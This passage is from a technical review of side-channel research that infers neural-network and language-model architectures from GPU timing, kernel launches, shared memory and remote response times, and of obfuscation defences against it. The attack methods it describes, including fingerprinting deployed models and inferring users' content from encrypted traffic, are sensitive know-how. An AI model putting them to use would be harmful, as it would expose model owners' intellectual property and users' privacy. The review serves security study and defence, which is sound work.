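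The 94.40% result for training doesn't carry over to inference. A single inference may be too short to produce a useful trace. A network that needs 6 ms per image would finish in three full time slices, giving an observer about three measurements. A busy server would provide a longer trace, as would a language model that takes several seconds to write an answer. In either case, the observer would have to record the candidate networks again during inference, which lacks training's backward pass.

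Optimisation would also remove a clue that helped identify networks during training. The eight VGG networks form four pairs, identical except that one of each pair has batch normalisation. During training, the GPU calculates the normalisation from each batch of images, which takes time. Once TensorRT has folded it into the convolutions for inference, both networks in a pair run the same kernels for the same time. If all other differences between networks remained visible, an observer could distinguish 16 patterns among the 20 networks, so the best possible accuracy would be 16/20, or 80%. The lost 20 points would matter little to an attacker, since the two versions would perform the same calculation.

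CUDA graphs could blur the pattern further. If a graph keeps the GPU supplied with work, fewer slices would end early, and the observer would learn mainly the inference's total running time, counted in slices. Kim and colleagues didn't test compiled networks or CUDA graphs, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The method fails against a neural network if both programs share the GPU through MPS, because MPS runs them side by side without time slices. NVIDIA acknowledged the reported attack but said such leaks are hard to eliminate without a significant loss of performance. It advised users to isolate very sensitive work with MIG or with Confidential Computing, its hardware protection for data in use.

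### Two paths through memory

In *TEXAS*, a 2026 master's thesis from the Politecnico di Milano, Motta timed two of the paths that data takes through a GPU. One runs through the texture units, which fetch image data for graphics programs. The other copies data from the GPU's main memory directly into the small shared memory inside each multiprocessor. Motta timed the paths in separate sessions, because each measurement would have disturbed the other, and gave both traces to one classifier. The target therefore had to run the same workload during both sessions. Motta recorded five million timing measurements in each session.

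The thesis's 30 models are 25 neural networks and five cryptocurrency-mining algorithms. Motta recorded every network during both training and inference but doesn't give separate F1 scores for each. The scores below, from an RTX 4070, therefore don't show how well the method works on inference alone.

| What the classifier had to tell apart | Choices | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, transformer, recurrent, diffusion or mining workload | 5 | 0.94 |
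| GRU or LSTM (two recurrent designs) | 2 | 0.96 |
| DenseNet or MobileNet | 2 | 0.93 |
| BERT, DeepSeek, Gemma or GPT-2 family | 4 | 0.89 |
| Models within the Gemma family | 5 | 0.82 |
| Three DeepSeek models and Qwen2-VL | 4 | 0.74 |
| DenseNet-121, 169 or 201 | 3 | 0.63 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 or tiny-sd (image generators) | 2 | 0.63 |

Related designs were generally harder to tell apart. The result of 0.63 for the two image generators is weak, because a guess would be right half the time. The three DenseNets differ mainly in depth, which an observer would need to know to recover a layer sequence.

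Horváth and colleagues had no such trouble with their three DenseNets, whose inference times differed clearly. Motta's data preparation may explain the contrasting results. The classifier received pieces of the trace 256 measurements long, each rescaled to remove its average delay. It therefore lacked the length of a whole inference, the measurement that best separates networks of different depths.

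The 0.94 score may also be optimistic. It comes from the last fifth of the same recordings that supplied the training data, and Motta kept the version of the classifier that scored best on that fifth. A new run of the same workload could differ more from the training data. The scores also don't establish that timing two paths is better than timing one, because Motta tested each path alone on only four categories, before adding the image generators. On those four, the texture path scored about 0.93 and the copy path about 0.70.

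With new training data for each GPU, the method scored 0.91 on an RTX 3050 and an RTX 5070, in tests with four categories and fewer models. Motta warns that a classifier trained on one type of GPU can't be applied directly to another.

### Estimating the number of layers

Motta also tried to estimate how many convolutional layers a network has, rather than only choosing its name from a list. The training data included ResNet-18, 34 and 101, DenseNet-169 and 201, MobileNetV2, and two kinds of workload with few or no convolutions. The test network, DenseNet-121, has 120 convolutional layers and was not in the training data.

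The average estimate ranged from about 80 to 107 layers, depending on the dataset and on whether the network was in training or inference. The best estimates came from training on small colour photographs and averaged 106.6. Estimates from inference were generally worse. Overall, the estimator was off by 27.9 layers on average. For pooling layers, it was off by 1.6 when the true number was five.

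The estimator's error of 27.9 on DenseNet-121 is larger than the error from ignoring the trace and always guessing the training average. In PyTorch's standard versions, the six convolutional networks in the training data have between 20 and 200 convolutions, with an average of about 97, so that guess would have missed by 23. On networks it had already seen, the estimator explained about 76% of the variation in layer count. But the test on DenseNet-121 doesn't show that it can count the layers of an unfamiliar network, and even a correct count would leave their order, sizes and connections unknown.

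### Kernel launches that cross MIG partitions

MIG's separate partitions should stop both of these methods, but Gu and colleagues found a signal that crosses them on the H100, a data-centre GPU. It comes from memory barriers, instructions that make a program's earlier reads and writes finish before later ones start. Launching a kernel triggers barriers that affect the caches of every partition on the chip.

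The team first noticed this when they profiled a program that did nothing but count. NVIDIA's profiler reported tens of thousands of barriers whenever a program in another partition launched kernels. Since a real attacker may not have a profiler, the team looked for an effect on timing. One kind of memory read took about 0.7% longer on average while the other partition launched kernels in quick succession. The attack uses only the times of these reads, which are otherwise steady enough for this small difference to stand out.

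The number of barriers depended on how often the kernels started, regardless of how many threads they had. A large layer therefore shows up only indirectly, because its kernel runs for longer, which delays the next launch and weakens the signal.

Language models produce a recognisable pattern of kernel launches. A model first processes the whole prompt at once, with long kernels and widely spaced launches. It then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with short kernels and frequent launches. The number of layers and the operations in each affect how many launches each token requires and how far apart they are.

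### Twenty language models during inference

Gu and colleagues tested 20 models from Hugging Face, a site that distributes open models. Thirteen only generate text, including Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3-0.6B, Gemma 3 1B and GPT-Neo 1.3B. The other seven, such as Google's Flan-T5, encode an input and then generate from it. All 20 have at most about three billion parameters. The team used 4-bit or 8-bit versions of any models that didn't fit in the partition's memory.

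Each model was recorded 300 times during inference, with varying prompts. Each trace lasted three seconds and gave the classifier 3,000 points. The classifier's average F1 was 94.28%, with 94.58% for the text generators and 93.71% for the other models. The points in a trace are too far apart to show individual launches. One inference by GPT-Neo 1.3B took about 19,000 launches, so if it filled the three seconds, each point would cover about six of them. The classifier used changes in the launch rate, which are enough to identify one of 20 known models but not to list a model's layers.

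Besides architecture, the traces depend on output length and batch size. For GPT-Neo outputs of 30 to 100 tokens, the team could determine the exact length 97.4% of the time. They varied the prompts when identifying models so that a classifier couldn't simply learn the length of a particular answer. They also assumed that the customer processes a fixed number of requests at a time, such as one, arguing that people who rent part of a GPU usually have light workloads. A server that keeps changing its batch size would change the spacing of the launches, and the team didn't test identification under those conditions.

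Earlier attacks across MIG partitions timed the PCIe connection between the CPU and the GPU, which all partitions share. According to Gu and colleagues, those attacks worked only on networks that were being trained or were too large for the GPU's memory, because inference with a model that fits in memory sends little data over the connection. Kernel launches remain detectable during such inference.

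The leak depends on the GPU's generation. The attack also worked on the H200, which is closely related to the H100. On the older A100 and A30, launches produced no signal, although some less frequent operations did. Changing the driver or CUDA version made no difference.

The team told NVIDIA about the leak on June 30, 2025. NVIDIA acknowledged the report, asked for a three-month embargo on publication, and lifted it on October 13. It gave no details of any fix for the H100's generation, but said that its newer Blackwell GPUs isolate partitions more strongly and so weaken the signal. Gu and colleagues didn't test a Blackwell GPU, and they couldn't test MIG together with Confidential Computing because NVIDIA hadn't yet released the driver for it. NVIDIA's advice to use MIG still holds against the time-slice attack, but on an H100, MIG doesn't hide when a customer launches kernels.

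### Whether CUDA graphs would hide the launches

Gu and colleagues don't name the software that ran the models or mention CUDA graphs. The 19,000 launches suggest that graphs were off, at least for GPT-Neo. If the model generated 30 to 100 tokens in that inference, it needed roughly 190 to 630 launches per token. A graph covering the work for one token would replace most of these with a single launch.

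How much a graph would hide depends on what triggers the barriers. If each request from the CPU triggers one, a graph would remove nearly all of them. The one remaining launch per token could be hard to detect, because the delay was already shrinking when the team left only tens of microseconds between launches. An observer who did detect it would learn how long each token took, which depends on the model's size but reveals little about its individual layers.

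If the GPU instead issues a barrier whenever one kernel finishes and another starts, the signal could still appear inside a graph, perhaps with more regular spacing. The experiment doesn't distinguish these possibilities, but running the same 20 models with graphs on and off would, if the team retrained the classifier on the traces recorded with graphs on.

Operator fusion, which merges code into fewer, longer kernels, should have a more predictable effect. Gu and colleagues expect it to make the attack harder, though an observer could still learn the launch patterns of fused models. None of the three co-tenant experiments reports running its targets through a deep-learning compiler, so their high scores apply to ordinary frameworks. There is no measurement of how far the scores would fall for compiled networks.

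### Background noise

In most of these tests, the observer and the target had the GPU to themselves. On a shared GPU, other customers may also be running programs. Under time-slicing, each extra program takes a turn, so the observer's delay can include several slices. If the target's slice lasts 1.5 ms and a third program's lasts 1.0 ms, the observer's task waits 2.5 ms, and the observer can't tell from that delay how much of it the target caused.

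Kim and colleagues tested this on the RTX 4090 by running one, two or three copies of a program that solves systems of equations. They trained a classifier at each of these three noise levels and tested each classifier at all three. The target networks were again being trained, and the images were the same ones the classifiers had learned from.

| Background programs while training the classifier | F1 with one running | F1 with two running | F1 with three running |
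|---|---|---|---|
| One | 86.99% | 75.39% | 50.16% |
| Two | 69.47% | 82.82% | 70.84% |
| Three | 61.88% | 78.28% | 87.82% |

Without background programs, the F1 on this GPU was 95.75%. Background noise lowered it to an average of 85.87% when the noise matched what the observer had prepared for, and 67.67% when it did not. The lowest F1 was 50.16%, when the observer had prepared for one background program and found three. This is still far above the 5% accuracy expected from guessing among 20 networks.

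The amount of noise mattered less than whether the observer had trained the classifier for it. With three background programs, the matched classifier did slightly better than with one. Kim and colleagues point out that an attacker can estimate GPU activity with a standard NVIDIA tool that ordinary users can run. The attacker could then choose a classifier trained for those conditions. This would be harder on a real shared machine, where programs start and stop and do different kinds of work. The test used identical copies of one program and kept their number fixed during each recording.

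Gu and colleagues instead tested the effect of noise by having one partition deliberately send a message to another, either launching kernels or staying idle, and measuring how much information got through. The rate was 1.57 kilobits per second when the two partitions were alone on the GPU, and 0.77, about half, when two other programs were each launching 3,000 kernels per second. The leak therefore survives moderate noise, but the team didn't test whether they could still identify language models under these conditions. An observer of someone else's model has only the launches that model makes, whereas a cooperative sender can repeat a signal until it gets through. Motta reports no test with a third program.

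### Address-translation caches in virtual GPUs

Some cloud providers rent out virtual GPUs, which appear to each customer as a separate device but take turns on one chip. Jin, Guo and Zhang, in *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (2026), used the caches (TLBs) that store recent translations from a program's memory addresses to physical ones. The observer fills such a cache with their own entries, waits for the other customer's turn, then times their own memory accesses to find which entries are gone. The missing entries show which parts of memory the other customer used, which could reveal different information from the length of that customer's turn.

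The team demonstrated this on a video game, where it revealed hidden opponents, and on websites, which they identified with up to 91% accuracy. They didn't test neural networks in either case study. They also found that a program on a virtual GPU uses the same memory addresses every time it runs. This could help an observer of neural networks, because a recording of a known network might closely match a customer's copy. However, a time slice lasts for milliseconds, long enough for a large network to touch much of its memory and overwrite most of the cache.

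The closest evidence on neural networks comes from an earlier attack on the same kind of cache across MIG partitions. According to Gu and colleagues, the attack identified convolutional networks, but only while they were loading into memory. NVIDIA says the H100 generation of GPUs closed that leak. NVIDIA decided that the virtual-GPU finding wasn't a bug, though it told Jin and colleagues that newer GPUs would isolate these caches better.

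Jin and colleagues argue that programs taking turns can't compete for a part of the GPU at the same moment, so an observer has to rely on changes that last from one turn to the next, such as missing cache entries. Motta's thesis attributes its delays to competition for the two memory paths, but its programs also shared the GPU without MPS, so the delays may instead come from data that the target pushed out of the caches. The classification scores are valid either way, but a defence that separates the memory paths might not work if the delays come from the caches.

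### Delays between separate GPUs

Customers who each have a whole GPU can still share other parts of a server. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, studied servers in which several GPUs share main memory. The observer uses their own GPU to time reads of their own data in main memory, which slow down when another GPU writes to main memory through the same memory controller. In one test, another GPU's writes added 336 nanoseconds to a read that normally took 845, but only 0.3 nanoseconds when that GPU used a different memory controller.

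The team tested language models running inference with part of their data in main memory. They used the length of each delay to estimate how many tokens the model had generated. When the team set the output lengths, the estimates ranked the answers by length almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99. When the models' outputs ended naturally, the correlation was 0.71 to 0.80. These figures cover only runs in which the observer could separate one request from the next, which was possible in six of nine attempts on the larger models. The team could also detect some models' refusals, but only if they were shorter than ordinary answers.

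None of this recovers an architecture. The observer had already recorded the same model to learn how its delays correspond to tokens. Without that recording, the observer could not tell whether a long delay meant a long answer or a slow model. The delay also depends on how many separate pages of main memory the other GPU accesses, and that number might reflect the sizes of a network's arrays. But in a test with artificial workloads, a classifier choosing among five sizes was right only 42% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

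The signal also needs sustained writing to main memory, averaging roughly 2 GB per second or more. Song and colleagues tried four ways of running a 7-billion-parameter model on vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, with an add-on that stores intermediate results in main memory. In all four, the observer did no better than chance at telling whether the model was active. That setup writes in short bursts, and a model that fits entirely in its GPU's memory would ordinarily write even less to main memory.

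## What a remote client can learn from response times

A remote client that receives an answer in one piece can time only the whole reply. This total includes network delay and queueing, and it does not show where one kernel ends and the next begins. Repeating a request and averaging the times reduces random variation but only gives a better estimate of the same total.

### Estimating depth from total time

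*Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels* (Duddu, Samanta and colleagues, 2018) proposes estimating a network's depth from its total inference time, then searching for a substitute network of that depth. The experiments used image networks on a 40-core Intel Xeon server processor, not a GPU, with measurements taken on the same machine. The paper only describes how the method could extend to a remote service.

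They also measured time differently from a client, using a Python function that adds up the processor time a program uses across all its threads. When many cores work at once, that total can be much longer than the time a client waits.

The team timed 100 networks of different depths and sizes and trained several models to predict depth from those times. The best, a random forest, had a typical error of about 1.9 layers. They then tried it and a similar method, boosted trees, on three small VGG-style networks, counting pooling layers toward depth.

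| True depth | Random forest's estimate | Boosted trees' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| 11 | 10.15 | 10.02 |
| 13 | 12.8 | 12.6 |

Duddu and colleagues rounded every estimate up, which made all six correct. Rounding to the nearest whole number would have made only three correct.

A search program proposed substitute networks of the estimated depth, trained them to imitate the target's answers, and used their accuracy to decide what to propose next. After 50 candidates, the best substitutes classified images with 85.3% to 86.1% accuracy, compared with 88.0% to 90.2% for the targets.

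These substitutes behaved much like the targets but had different architectures. The search couldn't have found any of the three original designs, because it replaced the targets' pooling layers with convolutions and allowed only 32, 64 or 128 filters per layer, while two of the targets had layers with 256. The team didn't report a search at a wrong depth for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how much the timing contributed to the substitutes' accuracy.

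Depth and time were only loosely related in the team's own data. Three variants of VGG16 took between 0.50 and 0.86 seconds, and three variants of the deeper VGG19 took between 0.55 and 1.11 seconds. A client who measured 0.8 seconds couldn't tell which of the two designs was running.

The relationship could be closer on a GPU when kernel launches take up most of the total time, though fusion and CUDA graphs would weaken it. Duddu and colleagues did not test any of this.

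### Two networks with the same total

Suppose network A has 100 layers and network B has 50. Each layer has a fixed overhead of 20 µs, whatever the size of the image. On a small image, the calculation takes another 10 µs per layer in A and 40 µs per layer in B. Both networks then take 3 ms.

If the client doubles the image's height and width, the calculation takes four times as long.

| | Fixed cost | Calculation, small image | Total, small image | Total, large image |
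|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 100 layers | 2 ms | 1 ms | 3 ms | 6 ms |
| B, 50 layers | 1 ms | 2 ms | 3 ms | 9 ms |

The client can now tell A from B, but still has trouble working out their depths. The increase in time, 3 ms for A and 6 ms for B, reveals how much calculation each network does. Depth affects the fixed part of the response time, which the client can measure only together with the network delay. If that delay is about 30 ms, the client has to know it to well within 1 ms to distinguish a fixed time of 2 ms from one of 1 ms. Many services also resize every image before processing it, in which case changing the image size would reveal nothing about the layers.

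Inference time can also vary between images of the same size. *On the Evaluation of User Privacy in Deep Neural Networks* (Shukla, Alam and colleagues, 2022) reports that the running time of PyTorch's max-pooling code on Intel CPUs depended on the values in the image, which helped an observer infer the class the network had assigned. The architecture was the same throughout, so a client who timed two networks on different images could mistake the effect of the images for a difference in architecture.

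### Depth and size of language models

A client can learn more from a language model, because it can vary the length of both the prompt and the answer. Suppose an answer of 10 tokens takes 0.5 seconds and one of 110 tokens takes 2.5 seconds. Each token then takes about 20 ms, leaving 0.3 seconds for the prompt, the network and any queue. By the bound on kernel time, arithmetic usually limits how fast the server processes a long prompt, while loading the weights limits how fast it writes each token if it handles one request at a time. The prompt processing time and the time per token therefore reflect different properties of the model.

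Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, used the time to the first token to estimate how many layers a model has. Their method, NightVision, relies on attention, the operation in which a language model compares each token with the others. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the prompt's length, so for long prompts the team approximates the time as

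*T* ≈ β × *N* × *d* × *p*² + α

*N* is the number of layers, *d* is the width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model), and *p* is the length of the prompt. The constants β and α depend on the hardware and software, and the team estimates them from models with known architectures.

Timing alone gives only the product of the number of layers, *N*, and the width, *d*. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers and a width of 3,072, a product of 86,016. Granite-3.1-2B has 40 layers and a width of 2,048, a product of 81,920. The products differ by only 5%, although Granite has 12 more layers.

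NightVision gets the width, *d*, from token probabilities instead of response times. Some services report the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote. NightVision collects these probabilities for the same tokens across thousands of prompts and arranges them in a table. The model calculates each row from *d* numbers, which limits how many rows can be independent of one another, and this limit reveals *d*. At the largest budget, this step used about 800 billion tokens per model, compared with 10 million for the timing.

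The team tested 32 open models on their own GPU servers, sending one request at a time. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the estimated number of layers was off by about 50% on average. For a slightly different group of models, the paper gives an average error of 25%. The best estimates were much closer, such as the one for Qwen2.5-7B, which was off by 16%, or between four and five of its 28 layers. For models below 3 billion parameters, the error often exceeded 100%.

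Most of the larger models in the test had between 28 and 40 layers, so guessing 32 every time would have given an average error of about 17%, which is better than the 25% to 50% from timing. Timing might be more accurate than a fixed guess for a model with an unusual number of layers, but the deepest model in the test had 48.

Taking more measurements hardly improved the estimates for the larger models, so the error probably comes from the formula rather than from noise. The formula is based on every layer using full attention. In the Qwen 3.5 models, some layers use a method whose compute doesn't grow with the square of the prompt's length, and the team had to fit these models separately. A client timing an unknown model wouldn't know which fit to use.

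### What changes on a live service

Ellis and colleagues had their servers to themselves. In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) found that response times from a commercial service can be less regular. The correlation between inference time and the number of tokens written was at least 0.987 for four open models running on a local GPU, but only 0.370 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, reached over the internet. Network delay varied by about 30%, while the time per token varied by more than a factor of two, even without extreme outliers, so most of the variation came from OpenAI's servers.

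Zhang and colleagues wanted to learn about users' content and say they did not aim to recover the architecture. Their observer watches a user's encrypted traffic and estimates from the reply time the number of tokens the model wrote, which Song and colleagues estimated from a neighbouring GPU. The same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others, so the observer could identify the language a user was translating into by combining this estimate with the lengths of the encrypted texts over 50 requests. Average precision was between 75.8% and 83.2% for three translation models on a rented server.

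The observer inferred which of two labels GPT-4o had given a text, because the model's explanations tended to be longer for one label than for the other. The inference was correct 74.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The observer also sent their own requests every minute and used them to adjust the estimates for changes in the server's load. The method neither required nor revealed the number of layers in GPT-4o.

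A client who reads the answer can count its tokens, so they can account for output length more easily than an eavesdropper can. But the time per token can also depend on the text. With speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. Predictable text is generated faster because the large model accepts more of the draft. Zhang and colleagues suggest speculative decoding as one possible reason for GPT-4o's irregular timing, though OpenAI's methods aren't public.

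*Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024) shows that timing can depend strongly on the request. An observer of encrypted traffic could use the delays between packets to tell, with 94.7% accuracy, whether a user had asked GPT-3.5 for the first 50 numbers or for 50 random ones. A client who measured the model's speed with only one of these requests could get a misleading figure. Some packets contained more than one token, so the delay between packets wasn't always the time per token.

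Cached prompts cause a similar problem. Many services save intermediate results from the prompts they process and reuse them when a new prompt begins with the same text. A client who repeats a long prompt to average out noise may then be timing the cache. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much time this caching saves. The saving was larger for larger models, but a client could not reliably estimate size from it, because it also depended on the GPU and the server's load. Caching saved less time for the same 7-billion-parameter model on an H100 than on an A100, and on a busy server, queueing and batching hid the saving almost completely.

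Caching has nonetheless revealed that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which turns a text into a list of numbers, is a decoder-only model. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, timed 17 providers' services in September and October 2024. They found that this model replied faster when a prompt began with the same text as an earlier one, even if the endings differed. Reusing saved results for a shared beginning works only in a decoder-only model, where the results for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. In an encoder, they also depend on the tokens after it, so a new ending would change all the saved results.

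OpenAI hadn't disclosed that the model was decoder-only. Response times on a live service showed this, but they distinguished only between two broad designs and didn't reveal the number or size of the layers. After the team reported its results, at least five providers changed how they share caches or what they tell customers about them.

### Choosing from ten language models

Picking a model from a list of candidates works better than estimating its dimensions. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) ran ten open language models on a server with two H100 GPUs and recorded the encrypted traffic during inference. They tested whether a random forest could identify each model from the encrypted traffic of its replies to prompts that weren't in the training data.

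| Measurements used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Packet timing only | 66.5% |
| Packet sizes only | 87.8% |
| Bursts of packets (sizes, durations and spacing) | 94.2% |
| All traffic measurements | 95.7% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so timing alone revealed a good deal. The timings were the delays between packets of a streamed answer, so a client who receives the whole answer at once would have less information. The team also recorded the traffic close to the server, which avoids most of the delay that the internet would add.

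The results don't show that the classifier recognised architectures. Two of the ten models share a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 design but were trained differently. Using all the measurements, the classifier recognised 100% of the replies from one and 96.7% of those from the other. Its most common mistake was to confuse a Phi model with a Llama model, although their architectures differ. Training affects the words a model chooses and the length of its answers, which in turn affect the traffic. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore describe the result as a fingerprint of the whole deployed system.

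### Informal estimates from token speed

People also estimate the size of commercial models from how fast they generate text, though a client can measure only the speed and has to assume everything else. In the simplest calculation, they assume that the GPU reads all the weights in use once for each token. If a service generates 50 tokens per second and its hardware reads 4,000 GB per second, the weights in use take up 80 GB. That means 80 billion parameters at 8 bits each, or 160 billion at 4 bits. If the provider spreads the model over eight such GPUs that read in parallel, the same speed could mean 640 GB. If speculative decoding also produces two tokens for each reading of the weights, the estimate doubles.

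The calculation also leaves out the time GPUs spend communicating with one another. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* includes this time in a theoretical model of how fast a provider could run a language model. In that model, top speed is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters, so a language model that writes half as fast would have about four times as many parameters. GPT-4o's time per token varied by more than a factor of two, which would change the estimated size by more than a factor of four. A provider may also run a language model below its top speed to serve more customers at once.

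*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) puts the uncertainty of model size estimates based on speed and price at a factor of two or more. Instead of timing, the paper uses the number of questions about obscure facts that a model answers correctly, since storing more facts takes more parameters. Hardware and server load don't affect the result, but the range of likely sizes is wider, at about a factor of three in either direction.

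## Trials of defences and what they cost

An owner or cloud operator can change the pattern a network's program produces, make the observer's clock less precise, or change how customers share the hardware. Researchers have tested only some of these defences against attacks that recover an architecture.

| Defence | What it changes | Tested against architecture recovery? | Observers it leaves untouched |
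|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation (splitting, adding or altering layers) | The program's pattern | Yes, against attacks using profiler data | A client who times the whole run, if the slowdown is small |
| Dummy kernels and random delays | The program's pattern | Proposed; one test simulated noise | Anyone who can average many runs |
| Coarser timers | The observer's clock | Proposed | Remote clients and people with their own equipment |
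| Equal time slices | Sharing | Proposed | Remote clients, profiler users, people with physical access |
| MIG | Sharing | Yes, and an attack crossed the partitions of an H100 | The same |
| One customer per GPU | Sharing | Proposed | The same, plus customers on other GPUs in the server |

There is little data on how much overhead defences add. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) compares nine kinds of defence, but gives only the direction or rough level of each overhead. For dummy operations, it lists longer execution time and high computational overhead.

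### How NeurObfuscator disguises a network

Obfuscation deliberately changes a network's timing while keeping its answers the same, whereas ordinary compilation changes the timing as a side effect of making the network faster. Li and colleagues built NeurObfuscator, a tool that makes eight kinds of change at three levels: the code that describes the network, the compiler's fusion rules, and the schedule, which determines how each kernel divides up its work.

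Four of the changes disguise the layer sequence.

| Change | What it does | Extra time for one convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Branching | Splits a convolution into two or four smaller ones and joins their results | 21–27% for two, 38–49% for four |
| Selective fusion | Stops the compiler from merging some operations into the convolution | 14–15% |
| Deepening | Inserts a convolution that passes its input on unchanged | 39–89% |
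| Skipping | Inserts a convolution whose weights are all zero and adds its output to the existing result | 70–130% |

Deepening works because ReLU leaves zeros and positive numbers alone. If *I* is a convolution that copies its input, then

ReLU(*I*(ReLU(*x*))) = ReLU(*x*)

The network gives the same answer, but the GPU really does run another convolution.

The other four changes disguise the layers' dimensions. Layer widening duplicates some of a layer's filters and adjusts the next layer's weights to compensate, for example by halving the weights applied to each copy. Kernel widening surrounds a filter with zeros, so a 3 by 3 filter becomes 5 by 5. Dummy addition adds an array of zeros to a layer's output. Schedule modification makes the GPU kernel process its data in blocks of a different shape.

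Making all these changes to every layer would be far too slow, so the tool searches for a good combination. It starts with 16 random combinations, runs each one, and attacks it with the predictors that the team had trained on TVM networks. It keeps the best half, then recombines and randomly alters them to produce new candidates. After about 20 rounds, the scores stop improving. Each candidate's score is

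*R* = average sequence error / [ε + ((*T* − (1 + *B*)*T*\*) / *T*\*)²]

*T*\* is the original running time, *T* is the running time with the disguise, and *B* is the budget, the extra time the owner will accept. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. For a 10 ms network with a 2% budget, the score is highest when the disguised version takes 10.2 ms and falls if it runs faster or slower, so the search looks for a disguise that uses the whole budget.

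With a 2% budget, the tool produced the sequence error of 2.44 by disguising a ResNet-18 on an RTX 3090. In a separate test, it disguised one convolution with 64 input and 128 output channels, which made the layer take 2% longer. The attack estimated 207 input and 93 output channels, an error of |207 − 64|/64 + |93 − 128|/128 = 2.51.

These results don't show how well the disguise hides a network from timing alone. A profiler took all the measurements during inference, and the three predictors for ResNet-18 used memory and cache counters as well as cycle counts. For the small-image networks, Li and colleagues averaged the error over predictors with and without those counters.

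The same predictors guided the search and scored its result, and the team had trained them only on undisguised networks. The search could therefore succeed by finding patterns that happened to confuse those particular predictors. An attacker who returns an empty list scores an error of exactly 1, so an error of 2.44 is worse than giving no answer. An error above 1 could mislead an attacker who trusts the prediction, but it doesn't hide any more of the architecture than an error of 1 does.

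The small slowdown is also a drawback. If the whole run takes only 2% longer, a client who identifies networks by their total time measures almost the same time as before.

### Learning to undo the disguise

In *NeuroUnlock*, Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the attacker also has the obfuscation tool. This is realistic because Li and colleagues published NeurObfuscator's code.

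The attack has two stages. First, a predictor infers the disguised network's sequence of layers from cycle counts, memory traffic and cache counters, which the team recorded during inference on an RTX 2080 Ti. A second model then translates that sequence into the original one. To train the translator, the team disguised random networks with NeurObfuscator and paired each predicted sequence with the true original. They assumed that the attacker knew the layers' dimensions.

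Ahmadi and colleagues also proposed a replacement defence, ReDLock. At each layer, it applies each of three changes (branching, skipping and deepening) with a 50% chance. It makes 20 versions of the network this way and keeps the one with the highest attack error.

| | NeurObfuscator | ReDLock |
|---|---|---|
| Error on random networks, before translation | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Error on random networks, after translation | 0.20 | 0.60 |
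| Error on four standard networks, before translation | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Error on four standard networks, after translation | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Average running time, compared with the original | 1.37 times | 2 times |

Translation removed about two-thirds of the error that NeurObfuscator had caused on random networks. It was less effective against ReDLock, but ReDLock doubled the running time, measured in GPU cycles. NeurObfuscator added 37% in the same test, so its 2% overhead on ResNet-18 isn't a reliable guide to its overhead on other networks.

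ReDLock's random choices hide which layers the tool changed, but each change still has a recognisable form. For example, two half-sized convolutions followed by a step that joins their results suggest that someone split a larger convolution. The drop from 0.74 to 0.60 shows that the translator could undo some of ReDLock's changes, although Ahmadi and colleagues argue that the random choices leave no pattern to learn.

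The team also tried to fool a disguised VGG-11 with altered images. The attack succeeded 98% of the time when they prepared the images on the original architecture, and 0.3% of the time when they used the disguised one. NeuroUnlock raised the success rate to as much as 75%. But images prepared on a public ResNet34, which belongs to a different family, succeeded 88% of the time, so hiding the architecture would have done little to protect this network. In the DeepSniffer experiment, substitutes from other families worked much less well, so the benefit of secrecy seems to depend on the target.

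### Later forms of obfuscation

A year after their attack, Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues (2023) published a defence against it, *DNN-Alias*. They stopped optimising against a particular predictor and instead tried to make a network's kernels resemble one another, using branching, skipping and deepening to reduce the standard deviation of the kernels' cycle counts, memory reads and memory writes. If a convolution and a fully connected layer produce similar measurements, they should be hard for any attack to distinguish.

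On standard networks running inference on an RTX 2080 Ti, the defence raised the average sequence error from 0.05 to 1.7 with a 20% time budget, and to 1.96 with a 60% budget. After NeuroUnlock, the error was still about 0.9, compared with 0.31 for NeurObfuscator.

However, the true layer sequences of the disguised networks differed from the originals by an average error of only 0.1, so an attacker who identified every disguised layer correctly would need about one correction per ten layers to recover the original. Most of the measured protection therefore came from the predictor's errors, and the team doesn't report retraining it on networks disguised with DNN-Alias. In their ResNet-20 example, the standard deviation of the cycle counts fell by 32%, which leaves differences between kernels that a retrained predictor might use.

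*ObfuNAS* (2022) proposes disguising a network as a less accurate architecture, so that even an attacker who reads the disguise correctly copies a poor design. It searches for changes that do this while limiting the number of arithmetic operations, to avoid slowing the network too much. A translator like NeuroUnlock might still learn to recover the original design from the disguised one.

Searching for a disguise also takes time, because NeurObfuscator has to compile, run and attack many candidates for each network. The owner needs expert knowledge of the compiler too. In 2024, Sun and colleagues got comparable protection from schedules alone, which a simple algorithm chose in a fraction of the time. They say non-experts can add the method to existing compilers.

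The NeurObfuscator experiments also suggest that schedules can be changed with little slowdown. Among 100 random schedules for one convolution, some raised the error in its inferred channel counts above 1 while adding only 1% to its running time. But a new schedule adds no false layers, so an attacker who retrains on networks with altered schedules and learns to read them recovers the real layer sequence.

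### Dummy kernels

Anwar and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, running extra kernels that do no useful work, such as random matrix multiplications. These would change the call counts and total times their attack relies on. They say the extra work should vary between runs, because an observer could otherwise identify and subtract it.

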